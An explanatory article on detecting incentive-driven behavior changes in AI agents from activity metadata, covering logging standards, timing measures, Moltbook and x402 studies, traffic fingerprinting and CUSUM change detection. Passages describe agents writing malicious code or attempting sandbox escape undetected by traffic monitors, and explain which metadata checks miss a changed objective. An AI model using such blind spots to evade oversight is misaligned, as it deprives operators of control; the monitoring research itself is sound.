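# Detecting incentive-driven behavior shifts in AI agents from activity metadata

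## What activity logs record about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as posting a message, calling a tool or paying for a service, and ordinary software carries them out. The person or company that configures and runs the agent is its operator. An incentive shift is a lasting change in an agent's behavior caused by a new reward, price or objective. For example, when a platform starts to pay for posts or an operator sets a new goal, the agent may act more often, at different times or in different amounts. Platforms, auditors and researchers may want to detect these shifts, but many of them cannot read what the agent writes. They have only activity metadata, which records when, how often and how much an agent acted (timestamps, counts, durations, sizes) but not the content of what it said or did. Most methods for analyzing these records come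 from older work on social-media bots and payment fraud.

In this invented example, an agent posts a short market summary to a forum every half hour. At 12:10 one day, the forum starts paying a few cents for each upvote. An observer who has never read the posts has the following log.

| Time | Account | Action | Duration | Tokens in / out | Message size | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:04 | A-204 | post | 6.1 s | 2,140 / 310 | 1,480 bytes | – |
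| 11:30:03 | A-204 | post | 5.8 s | 2,095 / 298 | 1,410 bytes | – |
| 12:00:05 | A-204 | post | 6.4 s | 2,160 / 322 | 1,530 bytes | – |
| 12:30:04 | A-204 | payment | 1.1 s | 640 / 45 | – | $0.01 |
| 12:30:11 | A-204 | post | 9.7 s | 3,880 / 505 | 2,390 bytes | – |
| 12:30:38 | A-204 | post | 9.2 s | 3,910 / 488 | 2,310 bytes | – |

The token columns measure how much text the model read and wrote, counted in fragments called tokens. The action label is the closest the log comes to recording content. The log has no column for the reward, so the observer has to learn from another source, perhaps the forum's own announcement, that payment began at 12:10. Up to noon the account posted once every half hour. At 12:30 it bought something and made two longer posts. Six lines are very weak evidence of a shift, since the agent may do the same every lunchtime.

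*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, classes timestamps, latency, token usage, resource consumption and monetary cost as "runtime metadata". It puts prompts, responses, tool arguments and returned results in a separate category. Activity metadata corresponds to the survey's runtime metadata, plus counts and message sizes.

### Why the observer may have no content

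Encryption is the most obvious reason an observer may have only metadata. When an agent runs on an employee's laptop, the company network shows an encrypted connection to a model provider's interface, often through a content delivery network that unrelated services share (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). The network does not reveal which program opened the connection, and it carries no trace of a model that runs on the laptop itself. Packet sizes, directions and timing stay visible, however, and *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an administrator could learn from them without inspecting private user content.

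One study applied 13 existing traffic-analysis methods to 3,114 recorded agent runs on 20 tasks. The methods used only packet headers and features such as direction, timing and length. The best method assigned runs to the correct one of five broad scenarios 72.7% of the time, compared with about a third for always guessing the most common scenario. Malicious runs were harder to detect. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but 189 of the 209 test runs were benign, so labeling every run benign would have been 90.4% accurate. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Metadata therefore carries information about the kind of work an agent is doing, but much less about its purpose when the work looks ordinary. An incentive shift may well be hard to detect for this reason, since an agent that posts for money does the same kind of work as one that posts for another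 reason.

A company with access to every prompt its agents receive may still prefer, for reasons of privacy or cost, not to store the prompts or not to let its security staff read them. Many agents also act on platforms that belong to someone else. In that case, the operator has the instructions, the platform has the messages, and an outsider gets whatever the platform's public interface returns.

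### What logging standards and the law require

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for logs, so that records from different software can be combined. A span is its record of one operation, with a start and an end. For each call to a model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the names of the operation and the provider. It also calls for the model's name, a conversation identifier and the type of any error where these exist, and recommends counts of input and output tokens. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's identifier, name and version.

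Logs omit content by default. Prompts, replies, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results are all "opt-in" fields, which a developer has to switch on. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that content is large and often sensitive, storage is expensive, regulations may apply, and the staff who maintain a system should not necessarily have access to its users' data. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, the document recommends storing content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference in the log. The conventions are not settled. Both documents have the status "development", and the project has since moved the conventions to their own repository, according to the notice *Moved* on its website. Content remains opt-in in the current version, according to a vendor's guide, TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*.

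A company that follows these defaults gets a log similar to the invented one. It lacks the last column because neither document has a field for money, so amounts must come from a payment record. But it also includes the model's name and the agent's version, so an analyst can check whether the software changed on the day the reward arrived.

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and "substantial modifications", and support monitoring once the system is in use. A substantial modification is, roughly, an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new objective could conceivably qualify, so the Act comes fairly close to requiring a record that could reveal an incentive shift. But for most high-risk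 systems the article specifies no fields, and it does not require providers to log prompts or outputs as such. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by biometrics. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the people who verified the result, and some content, namely the input data that led to a match.

The Act's logging duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The duty covers an agent that posts on a forum or buys data only if the Act classes its use as high-risk, and most such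 agents probably fall outside it.

### What sets an agent in motion

Interpreting an agent's timestamps requires knowing what woke it. Many agents run on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes them at set intervals to check for something to do. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that keep their memory and continue working between conversations. The timer fires without any message from the user. The model receives a standing prompt that points it to a short checklist, works through the list, and calls tools if it finds something to do. If it finds nothing, it returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software does not pass on by default. An idle waking may therefore appear in the operator's records, but not in those of a forum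 or a payment network.

The default heartbeat interval is 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's documentation, or an hour under certain kinds of login to Anthropic's models. The operator can change the interval, limit the heartbeat to certain hours, or turn it off. The software also skips or postpones a heartbeat when other work is queued, the checklist is empty, or no task on it is due, so even an agent that runs on a fixed schedule has gaps in its activity record.

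Outside events can also trigger an agent. Besides recurring jobs and one-off reminders, OpenClaw's scheduler accepts webhooks, which are automatic messages that another service sends when something happens there. Finally, the operator can give the agent a command. An event-driven agent runs when whoever triggers it is active, while a commanded agent follows its operator's daily schedule.

An agent that acts only on its heartbeat wakes when its timer fires, whatever its goals, so a new objective cannot wake it any sooner. The change may show only in how much the agent does per waking, such as how many posts it makes, how many tokens it uses or how much it pays. In the invented log, the wakings stay half an hour apart while the amount of work at 12:30 grows. An observer would miss this change by testing only the spacing of the wakings, but might find it by counting posts per waking. *OpenClaw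 AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a post that describes a similar real setup. A scheduled job starts every 15 minutes, takes the next item from a plan, and writes a new plan when the items run out.

An agent can sometimes change its own schedule, however. An OpenClaw checklist is an ordinary file that can hold tasks with their own intervals, and the agent can edit the file if its operator asks it to. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes but checks a forum every two hours could in principle rewrite that task to run every time it wakes. Its posting times would then change even though nobody had changed the heartbeat.

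### Three separate claims

Suppose that a month of further entries bears out the pattern at 12:30. It would be natural to say that the agent responded to the reward, but that sentence contains three claims:

- The activity changed. The process that produced the entries after 12:10 differs from the one that produced the entries before, by more than the account's ordinary variation.
- The incentive caused the change. Had the forum not begun to pay, the account would have carried on as it was.
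- The agent changed, and not its operator. The extra posts came from the agent's own choices in the face of the reward, without a new instruction or setting from the person who runs it.

An account can satisfy some of these conditions and fail the rest. If the operator installed a newer model that same afternoon, the activity changed, but the payment may not have caused it. If the operator read the forum's announcement and told the agent to post twice as much, the payment did cause the change, but through the operator's decision, and the agent was following instructions as before. Timestamps and counts are direct evidence of whether activity changed. To show that the incentive was responsible, an observer also needs the date of the reward and some idea of what would have happened without it. To tell whether the change came from the agent or the operator, the observer would want the agent's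 instructions and settings, which a default log leaves out.

### Moltbook and x402

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, modeled on Reddit, that opened in late January 2026. Agents post and comment in topical communities, vote each other up or down, and accumulate a reputation score called karma, a built-in reward that anyone can observe. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The site reported far more registrations, over 2.8 million within three weeks. Moltbook's public interface returns the time, votes, comment count and text of every post still on the site, so a researcher can work from the metadata alone and consult the content afterwards as a check.

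The surviving record omits posts that were deleted before it was downloaded. Chen and colleagues downloaded the posts on 9 February and again a week later, and found that 57,093 posts from the first collection were missing from the second. About 87% of the missing posts matched keywords for spam, mostly from operations to mint cryptocurrency tokens. On 9 February alone, accounts published 57,113 posts, of which the site removed 89%. Someone who downloaded the record only on the later date would have found about 6,100 posts for that day and no sign of the surge. Token minting has a direct payoff, so the deletions removed the kind of activity that someone studying incentives would look for. Too much also happens at once on a live forum to test cause and effect cleanly, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiments on an isolated replica.

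x402 is an open protocol for small automated payments over the web, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. The name refers to the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused for decades. A program requests some data or a service, and the server replies with the code, a price and an address for payment. The program signs a payment, typically in a digital token pegged to the dollar, and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server, or an intermediary acting for it, checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, and the server delivers what the program asked for. The buyer needs no account with the seller, and payments of a cent or less are practical, which suits agents that buy data one request at a time. The public ledger shows the time, the amount and the paying and receiving wallets. It does not show what the buyer received,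 so x402 comes closer than Moltbook to the situation of an observer who has metadata and nothing else.

Neither Moltbook records nor x402 payment records prove that a given account is an autonomous AI. Moltbook registers agents with an API key, a password for programs, and linking a human operator is optional. A person or a simple script with a valid key can also post. An x402 payment shows only that someone held the wallet's signing key. Activity patterns don't prove that an account is an AI either. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that involves no AI. In their small test on a single workstation, two detection rules that relied on behavior alone flagged every twin as an agent. Findings from either record therefore describe accounts and wallets, and attributing one to an AI agent requires separate evidence.

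## Measuring an agent's rhythm from timestamps

An agent's rhythm is the pattern of its actions in time: how evenly it spaces them, what hours they fall in, and whether they coincide with other accounts' actions. Most measures of rhythm start from the intervals between an account's consecutive actions. Suppose an account posts at 09:00, 09:30, 10:00, 10:30, 10:35, 10:40, 11:00, 11:30 and 13:00. The eight intervals are 30, 30, 30, 5, 5, 20, 30 and 90 minutes. Their mean (m) is 30 minutes, and their standard deviation (s), which measures how far they typically lie from the mean, is 24.9 minutes.

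| Measure | Formula | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation (CoV) | s / m | 0.83 | 0 is clockwork, 1 is purely random timing, higher values mean bursts and long pauses |
| Burstiness | (s − m) / (s + m) | −0.09 | −1 is clockwork, 0 is purely random timing, values near 1 mean extreme bursts |
| Entropy of intervals | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.30 bits | 0 if all intervals fall in one size class, 1.58 if they spread evenly over three |
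| Hour-of-day amplitude | (2/n) √(C² + S²) | 1.92 | 0 is even activity around the clock, 2 means always the same time of day |
| Synchrony with another account | mean(xy) − mean(x) · mean(y) | 0.30 | 0 is unrelated activity, 1 is the maximum |

Purely random timing means that an action is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. Burstiness is the CoV rescaled as (CoV − 1)/(CoV + 1), so it adds no information. To calculate the entropy, the analyst sorts the intervals into size classes, and p is the share of intervals in each class. Here, two of the eight intervals are under 10 minutes, five are 10 to 40 minutes and one is over 40 minutes. The entropy depends on the classes chosen. All three measures ignore the order of the intervals, so shuffling the intervals would not change them.

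The hour-of-day amplitude is calculated by placing each of the n actions on a 24-hour clock face, at 15 degrees per hour, and adding up the cosines (C) and sines (S) of the angles. An agent that posts every half hour, day and night, scores 0. The result here is close to the maximum only because the list covers four hours of a single day, so measuring habits requires a record of many days.

To measure synchrony, an analyst can compare the first account with a second one that posts at 10:31, 10:36, 11:02 and 13:01. The analyst divides time into half-hour slots and sets x to +1 for each slot in which the first account posted and −1 for the others, then sets y the same way for the second account. The second account posted in three of the nine slots, and the first account also posted in those three. *Collective Behaviour of Social Bots Is Encoded in Their Temporal Twitter Activity* (Duh, Slak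 Rupnik and Korošak, 2017) uses this method with the same half-hour slots.

### Timing in the detection of social bots

Researchers first applied such measures on a large scale to distinguish automated Twitter accounts from people. They usually combined timing with other evidence. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) lists timing alongside an account's network, profile, friends, content and sentiment. Its examples of timing measures are the average time between posts and how closely the timing resembles a purely random process. A few groups tried using timing alone.

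Costa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *RSC*, studied more than 35 million posts on Twitter and Reddit. The intervals between a user's posts had two typical lengths, a tail of very long gaps, and spikes at regular periods, and long intervals tended to follow long ones. Their model reproduces all four patterns by having a simulated user alternate between posting, resting and sleeping. They flagged accounts whose intervals fit the model badly as suspected bots, and more than 94% of the flagged accounts were bots.

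Synchrony is another clue, since people cannot act in step with one another for long. DeBot (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2016) compared the activity of many Twitter accounts, allowing for small, varying delays between them. It needed no labeled examples, reached a precision of 94%, and had collected about 545,000 suspected bots after a year. RTbust (Mazza, Cresci and colleagues, 2019) used only the timestamps of 10 million retweets. A neural network compressed each account's retweet history into a few numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped accounts with similar histories. RTbust classified large groups with a suspicious pattern as bots. It reached an F1 score of 0.87, against less than 0.76 for competing methods. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all bots that a method finds, and has a maximum of 1.

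The study of the British referendum on EU membership is harder to evaluate because it reports no accuracy. Duh and colleagues collected 33 million tweets containing the word "brexit" from 4.7 million users and kept the 10,000 most active users. They then looked for "tweetstorms", runs of tweets less than ten clock units (presumably seconds) apart. They took candidate bots from the top 5% of users by number and length of tweetstorms, and candidate humans from the bottom 5%. Of these, 125 bots and 218 humans had accounts that could still be checked with BotOrNot, an existing detector, which gave the supposed bots significantly higher scores. Because the study compares only the two extremes, it doesn't show how well tweetstorms would sort the accounts in between. BotOrNot's scores are also estimates, so they can't establish who ran each account.

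Its results on synchrony are more useful for the study of agents. Among both bots and humans, the correlation between any two accounts was weak, but in random groups of 20 accounts, half hours in which many members posted were far more common than they would have been if the accounts were independent. This is probably partly because everyone was following the same campaign. Simultaneous activity can therefore arise without coordination, and a reward announcement would also reach many agents at once.

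High scores on such datasets are weaker evidence than they seemed. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) found that a short series of yes-or-no questions about an account did nearly as well as the best detectors on most available datasets. Detectors trained on some datasets also did poorly on others, even when the researchers pooled several for training. The detectors had largely learned how each dataset's makers chose and labeled accounts. The study examined Twitter benchmarks in general, not timing methods, but a timing threshold tuned on one dataset could fail on another for the same reason. The accuracies above are best read as records of what worked on Twitter in the 2010s.

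### Regular and irregular accounts on Moltbook

Every account on Moltbook is supposed to belong to an AI agent, so classifying accounts as human or bot isn't useful there. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) asked instead which agents ran on their own and which posted because their operators had prompted them. Under Moltbook's instructions, as Li describes them, agents checked the forum on a "heartbeat" of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at steady intervals, and an operator who prompts it at odd moments should disturb that rhythm.

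Li collected 226,938 posts from the forum's first fourteen days and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between posts for each account with at least five posts, which was 9,838 of 55,932 accounts. Li excluded comments, because they are often reactions to other accounts' activity, and discarded intervals of less than a second as duplicate submissions.

| CoV | Li's label | Accounts | Share |
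|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li interprets a CoV below 0.5 (15.3% of the accounts) as a sign of autonomy and a CoV above 1.0 (54.8%) as a sign of human influence. Li therefore argues that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous. Accounts with a CoV above 1.0 started the talk of AI consciousness, the mock religion "Crustafarianism" and the cryptocurrency promotion, and no clearly regular account started any of the six viral themes that Li traced.

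Irregular timing is weak evidence that a human prompted the agent, because a heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, not when it posts. If an agent wakes on a perfect timer and independently posts at each waking with probability p, the CoV of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − p). The CoV is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wakings, and it is 0.95 if the agent posts at one waking in ten. Quiet hours have a larger effect. An agent that posts every half hour from 08:00 to 20:00 and pauses overnight has a CoV of about 2.35, so it is classed as "very irregular" even though nobody ever prompts it.

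Moltbook's busiest accounts show that automated activity can be irregular. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of a 40-day record. Ninety-nine had a CoV well above 0.7, the study's threshold for irregularity. Yet their median intervals were under four minutes, and the most active account performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person can type. The accounts worked in rapid bursts with idle periods in between, as a program does when it sends a batch of requests. The study counted comments as well as posts, so its figures are not directly comparable with Li's, but they show that an account with irregular timing is not necessarily run by a human.

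Regular timing is better evidence, but a low CoV over a long record suggests only that an account runs on some kind of timer. It does not show who set the timer or whether the operator also wrote the posts. Many accounts in Li's regular group probably ran on timers faster than the four-hour heartbeat. The median account in that group made 11.3 posts a day, while a four-hour heartbeat wakes an agent only six times. Two posts per waking would not explain the difference, because alternating short and long gaps would raise the CoV. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote an instruction that had agents check Moltbook every 30 minutes, and the forum changed its instructions several times.

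An account with few posts can have a low CoV by chance. If an account posts five times at random moments, its four intervals will score below 0.5 in 13% to 20% of cases, depending on which of the two usual standard deviation formulas the analyst uses. With ten posts, the figure falls to about 3% or less. Li's share of regular accounts, 15.3%, is within the range that chance would produce if every account had only five posts. Many had more, so chance cannot account for the whole group, but a minimum of five posts is too low to label any single account with confidence.

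Li got a firmer result by comparing the timing of different accounts' comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected in the initial period, and nearly all of their comments with a readable timestamp fell on 5 February. There were 877 posts with comments from at least two of the four. The median gap between those comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Independent agents are unlikely to comment so close together on hundreds of posts. The timing does not show whether one operator ran all four accounts. Their wording varied more than that of ordinary accounts, which Li takes as a sign of either several operators or deliberate variety.

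### The Moltbook shutdown as a test of the method

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, and so looked for outside evidence and reported some in the first version of the study, posted on 7 February 2026. The share of accounts whose owners had no Twitter followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the most irregular, and signs of human influence in the text also became more common. In the revised version of 12 February, which used more data and a CoV based on posts alone, neither ownership nor simple text markers were significantly associated with timing. Li's main evidence in the revised version therefore came from an accident.

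A security breach forced Moltbook offline, for about 44 hours according to Li. The site reset all agents' access tokens before it came back on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, because their operators were there to renew the tokens, and that the CoV therefore measures human involvement.

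The comparison of early returners (87.7% irregular) with all accounts (36.9%) uses the wrong baseline. The 36.9% comes from the first version, in which Li classified 2,877 of 7,807 accounts with three or more posts as irregular. The revised version uses a different rule and reports an overall share of 54.8%, but it repeats the old comparison and test statistic. If the 87.7% figure still holds under the new rule, early returners would still stand out, but by 33 percentage points instead of 51.

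More seriously, the revised version also gives the opposite explanation. In a passage on how the mix of accounts changed over time, Li reports that regular accounts rose from 9.2% of active accounts before the shutdown to 47.9% from 3 to 6 February, and attributes this to heartbeat agents needing no manual reconfiguration and resuming posting before human operators did. Both percentages may be correct, since one covers six hours and the other about three days, but the two explanations contradict each other on whether the reset locked heartbeat agents out until a person stepped in. If either group returning first would have confirmed the method, the shutdown did not test it.

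Much of both results could be an artifact of the gap left by the shutdown. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, 20 times before the shutdown and 20 times after it, with a 44-hour gap in between. Its CoV is 0 if the gap is excluded, but including the gap raises it to about 1.26, which counts as irregular. Li does not describe removing the outage from the intervals. If the gap stayed in, accounts that posted before the shutdown and came back promptly would tend to look irregular, whoever ran them. The figure for 3 to 6 February comes from a three-day window that excludes the gap, and the regular accounts reappear in it. Short windows also make accounts look more regular in general. When Li extended the record from ten days to fourteen, the longer window alone lowered the regular share by 4.7 percentage points.

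The length of the outage is also uncertain. Li's stated times, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. The study's introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would make the outage about 44 hours long. But Li also counts 101 comments by the four prolific accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is right, and Zerhoudi and colleagues find a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Li completed the work in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The CoV figures can still be used to describe how evenly Moltbook accounts posted, but they have no sound validation as a measure of human control.

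### Daily rhythms of x402 payers

On the payment protocol x402, the time of day separates groups of accounts fairly well. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 days of payments on the blockchain Base. It first grouped the paying wallets by where their money came from and where it went. Some wallets paid themselves or belonged to closed loops that no money left, and the study calls these payments provably manufactured. Others paid sellers that shared a source of funds with them, which suggests a common operator without proving one. A third group paid services that advertise in a public catalog and have no visible link to an operator's cluster.

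Ling and colleagues then calculated the hour-of-day amplitude of every wallet with at least 50 payments. The median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services, 0.12 for the operator-linked wallets and 0.08 for the manufactured payments. The payers of advertised services had a clear daily cycle, while the other groups paid at nearly the same rate day and night. The measure doesn't depend on which hours are busy, so a payer's time zone doesn't affect it. It has to be calculated separately for each payer, because customers on several continents add up to a flat curve even if they all sleep at night.

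The study uses the AUC to measure how well the amplitude separates two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.85 for payers of advertised services against manufactured payments and 0.78 for the same payers against operator-linked wallets. The second figure is lower partly because some operator-linked wallets also have a strong daily cycle, with 7.4% of them scoring above 1.5. Real customers may be behind some of those wallets.

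Part of the separation may come from the amount of data per wallet. Fifty payments at random times produce an average amplitude of about 0.25, and this chance amplitude shrinks as the number of payments grows. A wallet that made all its payments in one afternoon would score close to 2, like the invented list of posts. Payers of advertised services had a median active span of 16 days, against 220 days for the manufactured group, so short periods of use could have raised the payers' scores. Chance alone would not raise a median to 0.79, but a comparison of wallets with similar numbers of payments and similar active spans would be more convincing.

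Li treated an even rhythm on Moltbook as a sign of a genuine autonomous agent, but on x402 a flat daily curve is typical of scripts that move an operator's own money around. A daily cycle there suggests that human demand drives the payments. An autonomous agent that buys data around the clock for a real purpose would have the same flat curve as the scripts. Ling and colleagues count perfectly periodic payments as evidence that the activity is manufactured, but not as proof, since a legitimate agent may pay on a schedule. They classify payments by where the money ends up and use timing only as a supplement.

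### Fingerprints in encrypted traffic

An observer on the network sees much finer timing than a forum or a ledger records. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that identifies agents from encrypted traffic between a user and an agent service. AgentPrint counts the packets and bytes in each short slice of time and uses a neural network trained to recognize the resulting sequences. For example, an agent that searches the web and then summarizes what it finds produces two bursts, while one that draws pictures produces a little text, a pause and a large transfer.

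AgentPrint distinguished 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866, and five broad types of behavior with an F1 score of 0.924. The first score is for traffic that comes only from those 50 agents. When the traffic also included unfamiliar agents, the median score for the known ones stayed above 0.80. The prompts helped raise these scores, because the researchers wrote them to bring out each agent's special functions. An email-writing agent asked a casual question about health may just answer in text, and its traffic then looks like that of many other agents.

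Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, studied traffic between agents that delegate tasks to one another through A2A, an open protocol. On recorded traffic from real agents, a classifier that saw no message content identified the type of task about six times as often as guessing would. In another test, with six types of task, message timing alone gave 84% accuracy and message volume alone gave 68%, compared with 17% for guessing. Tasks were at least as easy to identify from the traffic of ordinary microservices, the small programs that exchange requests inside a large web application, which suggests that structured, repetitive work leaves a recognizable trace whether or not a language model directs it.

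The method also failed to recover workflows whose shape was absent from the classifier's training data. This limit matters for detecting incentive-driven shifts because an agent with a new objective may well combine familiar steps in a new way, and a classifier of this kind would have no category for the result.

### Why these classifications miss a changed objective

All of these methods assign an account or a session to a category, such as bot, heartbeat agent, manufactured payer or web search, but an incentive shift can change an agent's behavior without changing its category. Suppose the agent from the invented forum posts every half hour, day and night, until the reward arrives, and then posts every five minutes. Its output rises sixfold, but its CoV stays at 0 because the CoV divides by the mean, which cancels out the rate. Its hour-of-day amplitude also stays at 0.

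The CoV for the whole record does change, but misleadingly. With equal numbers of 30-minute and five-minute intervals, it is 0.71. Li's scheme would move the agent from "very regular" to "mixed", a class that may indicate some human involvement, although the agent followed a strict timer throughout.

The reverse problem arises when the objective changes and the work stays the same. In the ANT tests, Li and colleagues found that four of the 13 traffic-analysis methods detected nearly all attacks on websites, which involve conspicuous scanning. In other runs, an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox. Those runs looked like ordinary programming from outside, and the same four methods detected none of them.

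Rhythm measures can still help if the analyst compares an account with its own past instead of with other accounts. For that comparison, the analyst needs measures that change with the amount of activity, such as posts per hour, and an estimate of how much those measures vary when nothing has happened.

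## Detecting that an agent's activity has changed

A change point is the moment when the process generating an agent's activity changes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the search for change points to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. To detect one, the analyst models the baseline, scores each new day by how much better a changed rate explains it than the baseline does, adds up the scores, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

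Suppose an agent has averaged 40 actions a day and then starts to average 48. If its actions occur at random times, its daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3 actions. Even before the change, the agent takes 48 or more actions on about one day in eight, so a single day that busy is only weak evidence of a change.

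### Adding up the evidence day by day

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. The analyst works out how probable the day's count would be at the new rate and divides that by how probable it would be at the old one. For Poisson counts with a baseline of λ a day and a new rate μ times as high, the logarithm of this ratio is x ln μ − λ(μ − 1), where x is the day's count. This is the day's score. With λ = 40 and μ = 1.2, it equals 0.182x − 8, so a day with 44 or more actions raises the total and a day with 43 or fewer lowers it. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, give the rule for updating the total, S:

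S today = max(0, S yesterday + x ln μ − λ(μ − 1))

The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, a year of ordinary days would build up a large negative total that evidence of a change would first have to cancel out. In these invented counts, the agent's rate rises on day 4.

| Day | Actions | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −1.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 39 | −0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
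| 5 | 44 | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 53 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| 7 | 42 | −0.34 | 2.46 |
| 8 | 51 | 1.30 | 3.76 |
| 9 | 47 | 0.57 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 55 | 2.03 | 6.35 |
| 11 | 46 | 0.39 | 6.74 |
| 12 | 49 | 0.93 | 7.67 |

With a threshold of 6.9, the alarm comes on day 12. The best estimate of when the change began is day 4, the first day after the total was last zero.

The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. With a threshold of b, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^b days, so this setting allows at most about one false alarm per 1,000 days. The actual average wait is usually longer, so an analyst can use simulation to find a lower threshold that brings it closer to 1,000 days.

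The delay depends on how fast the total climbs after a change. Before the change, the score averages −0.71 a day. Afterwards it averages 48 ln 1.2 − 8, or about 0.75 a day. This figure is the information gain, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two distributions. Dividing 6.9 by 0.75 gives a delay of roughly nine days. When false alarms must be very rare, no other method can have a meaningfully shorter worst-case average delay, according to a theorem that Halme and Koivunen review.

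The delay grows with the logarithm of the wait between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about three days. The delay depends far more on the size of the rise. If the agent went from 40 actions to 44, instead of to 48, the information gain would fall to 0.19 a day and the delay would grow to about 36 days.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a simulated series. Its mean rises at the 500th observation by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it produced a false alarm at the 112th observation.

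The Shewhart chart, an older method, tests each day's count separately. To keep false alarms about as rare in the example, it would have to flag only days with at least about 62 actions. At the new rate, the first such day comes after about a month on average.

### Uneven days

A simpler test fixes its length in advance. Suppose the analyst counts an agent's actions for n days after a chosen date and compares their average with the known baseline. A 5% two-sided test with 80% power reports a change in 5% of cases when there is none, and in 80% of cases when the rate has risen to 48. It needs

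n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / 8²

With a Poisson variance of 40, this is about five days. The test is quicker than CUSUM because the analyst checks only once and accepts a 5% risk of error, whereas an analyst using CUSUM checks every day and has to keep false alarms rare for years. The single check suits a reward with a known start date.

The daily action counts of most real agents are probably overdispersed, meaning they vary more than they would if the timing were purely random. If the variance is ten times the mean, the standard deviation is 20 actions instead of 6.3, and the fixed test needs about 49 days instead of five.

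Overdispersion harms CUSUM more if the analyst ignores it. With Poisson scores and a threshold of 6.9, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every two weeks for an agent that never changed. Scores that allow for the larger variance reduce false alarms to an acceptable rate, but the information gain falls to about 0.08 a day and the detection delay grows to nearly three months.

Activity can also vary less than a Poisson model assumes. An agent that wakes every half hour and posts each time makes exactly 48 posts a day. One extra post would be a clear departure from that pattern, but a Poisson model would count it as normal variation.

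The analyst can remove the predictable part of the variation. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapts CUSUM to counts with regular cycles and illustrates the method with call-center data. In the running example, the agent might average 44 actions on weekdays and 30 on weekend days, for an average of 40 overall. Ordinary days should lower the CUSUM total. Five ordinary weekdays lower it by 3.9 when measured against the weekday baseline of 44, but leave it almost unchanged when measured against a flat baseline of 40.

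Other variation comes from the agent's own actions. On a forum, a post attracts replies, the agent answers them, and the answers attract more replies. A Hawkes model, also called a self-exciting model, describes this by letting every action raise the rate for a while:

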